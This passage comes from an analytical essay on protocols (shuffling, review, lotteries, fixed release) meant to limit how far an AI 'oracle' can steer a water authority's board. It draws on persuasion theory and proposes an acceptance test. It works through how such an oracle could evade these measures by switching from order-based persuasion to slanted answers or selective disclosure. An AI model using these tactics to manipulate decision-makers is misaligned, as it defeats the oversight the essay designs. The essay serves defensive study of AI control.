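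These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how strong the substitute is. If slant were worth less than about 0.035 points per answer, the oracle would stay with the plan and the shuffle would remove the full 96%. If it were worth more than 0.83 points, the oracle would have used slant from the start and the shuffle would remove nothing. If the oracle could use both at once, the shuffle would reduce its influence by 60%, from 16 points to about 6.4.

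Shorter plans could also serve as substitutes. A two-part plan works in half of all orders, so it would beat slant if it moved the board by more than 12 points. But a plan may backfire when its parts arrive in the wrong order. If advisers who read the contract plan out of order became suspicious and moved the board 1 point away from membranes, the plan would be worth 10/24 − 23/24, or about −0.5. The oracle would then do better to drop it, even without a substitute.

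The same reasoning applies to readers. Suppose each answer goes to one of four advisers, chosen at random. An answer tailored to one adviser, worth 2 points with that adviser and nothing with the others, has an expected value of 0.5 points. The oracle would do better with a blander answer worth 0.6 points with any of them.

Combining measures helps most when one measure blocks the strategy the oracle would switch to in response to another. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of slanted batches but only 20% of batches that contain the plan, and a stopped batch has no influence.

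| Measures in use | Expected gain from the plan | Expected gain from slant | The oracle's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Shuffle | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Review | 8 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Shuffle and review | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Review alone reduces influence by 20% and shuffling alone by 40%, but together they reduce it by 88%. An authority that tested them only separately would seriously underestimate their combined effect.

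### Which measures affect which routes

The table compares the five measures with the four routes of influence. The entries come from reasoning about each step, since nobody has measured them on an oracle.

| Route | Questions fixed in advance | Hold | Review | Shuffle | Assignment by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
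| Actions between answers | Weakens | Removes | Weakens | Weakens | Leaves alone |
| Feedback from readers | Removes | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Weakens |
| Slant | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Weakens | Leaves alone | Weakens slightly |

Both entries marked "removes" apply only within a single batch. They also hold only if nobody trains the oracle on its readers' reactions and the board makes no related decisions until the last answer is released.

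Assignment does little against slant, so review is the main obstacle to it. An authority with spare money should spend it on better reviewers before a more elaborate lottery.

### What the theory of persuasion adds

Economists have a theory of how far a sender can steer a receiver by choosing what the receiver learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that rises to 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. It therefore points to guilt with probability

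0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

After such a result, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The judge convicts 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting belief, as they do here, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating would give the sender a larger gain. If a perfectly rational board starts at 30% for membranes and needs 50% to choose them, an oracle can't get the board to choose them more than 60% of the time. A single answer can reach that limit, so shuffling would not lower it.

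The ceiling doesn't apply to a real board, though. Little (2023) notes that models with a fully rational receiver assume the receiver understands the sender's strategy. The water authority doesn't know the oracle's strategy, or even whether it has one. A board that mistook slanted answers for impartial ones might choose membranes every time.

The theory also assumes that the sender can't hide an inconvenient result. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, let the sender run extra investigations in private and disclose only some of the results. The sender then falls short of the ceiling if it could gain from disclosing selectively and the receiver is unsure enough how many investigations the sender can run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes cases where a sender can still reach the ceiling. This is a modest reason for the authority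 to have advisers ask what an answer may have left out.

A sender gains nothing by giving a rational receiver information in stages, but Azrieli and Das (2025) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the sender can gain when the receiver is biased. In one of their examples, the receiver moves only halfway from the old belief to the one given by Bayes' rule. If this receiver starts at 50% and gets one favourable and one unfavourable signal, each 75% accurate, the final belief is 49.1% if the favourable signal comes first and 50.9% if it comes last, a difference that would matter only in a very close vote.

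A sender can gain more by choosing each message based on earlier ones. In Azrieli and Das's version of the trial, the judge starts at 25% and has the same bias. With a single report, the prosecutor wins a conviction one time in three. A series can do better because the judge never becomes certain of innocence, so the prosecutor can keep sending reports, though the chance of conviction can't exceed 62.5%. This strategy would be hard for an oracle that keeps no memory between questions. Azrieli and Das also show that a series gains nothing if the reader's bias applies only once, after all the evidence is in. This is another reason to ask each adviser for only one opinion, at the end.

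Theoretical work on slant is less reassuring. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) shows that a sender with enough signals can make a reader believe anything if the reader treats related signals as independent. In the paper's worst case, the sender wants the reader to be at least two-thirds confident of the opposite of the truth. One signal achieves this a third of the time, three coordinated signals half the time, and ten signals two-thirds of the time. The order of the signals makes no difference, as in the earlier example of slant. But in the three-signal version, a reader who knew how the sender had coordinated the signals would always learn the truth.

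In Gundogan and Bastopcu's *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (2025), the sender controls only when the receiver learns about a changing situation, but still benefits. Fixing the release date in advance takes this power away from the oracle. *Information Greenhouse* (2024), which is about patients who avoid medical tests, finds that news given between two actions can shape the second and reward the first. This is another reason to bar the board from acting between answers. By contrast, *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) finds that persuasion becomes less likely as delay becomes more burdensome, but the burden falls on the sender in that model and on the authority under the protocol.

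*Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) describes persuasion as deciding who gets to know what. In this protocol, a lottery chooses the readers instead of the oracle. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the sender can't see what else the receiver has read, but sees what the receiver does after each round. Ending the session prevents the oracle from seeing how its readers act.

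Nobody seems to have modelled a sender whose messages arrive in a random order. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) may come closest, with a sender who designs some of the stages while somebody else fixes the rest. The 40% figure therefore comes from combining the logic of security games with invented effects, and an experiment would be much better evidence.

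### An acceptance test

The authority, or more realistically several authorities together, could run that experiment before relying on the protocol. They would recruit people or AI models as steerers and ask them to influence a panel of readers. The subject should be another district's past decision, so that nobody acts on the result.

Each steerer gets the 12 questions and a file of facts, and a coin toss decides which of two designs they promote. They may write only true statements. Panel members rate both designs before and after reading what their steerer wrote, and the score is how far their ratings move towards the design the steerer promoted. Because about half the steerers promote each design, the designs' real merits roughly cancel out.

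| Version | When steerers write their answers | Release | Score in the central example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowing the order and the readers | No protocol | 10 |
| 2 | The same answers as in version 1 | Protocol | 0.4 |
| 3 | After learning the protocol's rules | Protocol | 6 |

The last column assumes that shuffling is the only measure. In the real test, a batch that reviewers stop would count as no movement.

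The steerers in version 3 can test answers on a practice panel and revise them until their scores stop improving, but they never see the final draw. A laboratory experiment that Frechette (2017) describes has a similar revision stage. Senders first commit to a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, then learn the colour and may revise their choice.

The authorities should decide what counts as failure before they start. They might say that the protocol fails unless they are 95% confident that version 3 moves the panel by less than 2 points. By that standard, shuffling alone fails in the central example, even though it reduces influence by 40%. The protocol should also fail if version 3 scores no lower than version 1, or if honest writers with no design to promote leave the panel much worse informed with the protocol than without it. If the steerers can't move the panel in version 1, the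 test is void, because there is no influence for the protocol to reduce.

A convincing test would be large. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, distinguishing a score of 10 from a score of 6 takes about 610 readers in each version. Confirming that influence is below 2 points takes about 1,200, even if the true influence is zero. These numbers assume independent readers, but the quirks of a steerer's batch affect everyone who reads it, so the test also needs many steerers.

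AI models could replace some of the panel. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instructs language models to act as readers with particular biases, such as treating related signals as independent. These simulated readers would make cheap practice panels, but their results should not determine whether the protocol passes. How a model behaves when told to treat related signals as independent is little evidence of whether water engineers make that mistake.

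Even a clear pass shows only that these steerers failed. A more capable oracle might succeed, so the authorities should use the best steerers they can find.

### Oracles that miss the substitute

One objection is that this assumes too capable and well-informed an oracle. It might never think of switching to slanted answers, or might not know that it needed to. Security researchers have had similar doubts about attackers. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that the usual model assumes attackers watch the guards for some time, and that earlier work had questioned this assumption. An oracle that forgets every session can't observe the protocol over time, but it might still have learned the rules in training.

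*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) considers an attacker who learns the defender's lottery only with some probability. Applied to the central example, if the oracle knows about the shuffle with probability p and otherwise uses the old plan, its expected influence is

6p + (10/24)(1 − p)

If p is 10%, this comes to about 1 point, so shuffling has reduced influence by 90%. If p is 50%, it comes to 3.2 points, a 68% reduction. Shuffling may therefore reduce a limited oracle's influence by more than 40%, but the authority can't measure p, and p could rise without warning when a developer updates the model.

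The objection is weaker for unplanned slant. A present-day system may lean towards membranes simply because its training text was favorable to them. It has no order-dependent plan for the shuffle to disrupt, so its influence stays at 6 points after the shuffle.

Training could also lead an oracle to slant its answers instead of relying on their order, even if it doesn't understand the protocol. Suppose a developer compares several versions of a model and keeps the one whose answers readers find most convincing. If those readers always see the answers in random order, a version that relies on order to persuade them will rarely win, but one that slants its answers might.

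For present systems, the authority should measure slant first. For instance, it can ask the oracle the same questions with the names of the two designs swapped and see whether the answers still favour membranes. Shuffling takes almost no effort and is worth keeping, but the authority should repeat the acceptance test whenever it changes models.
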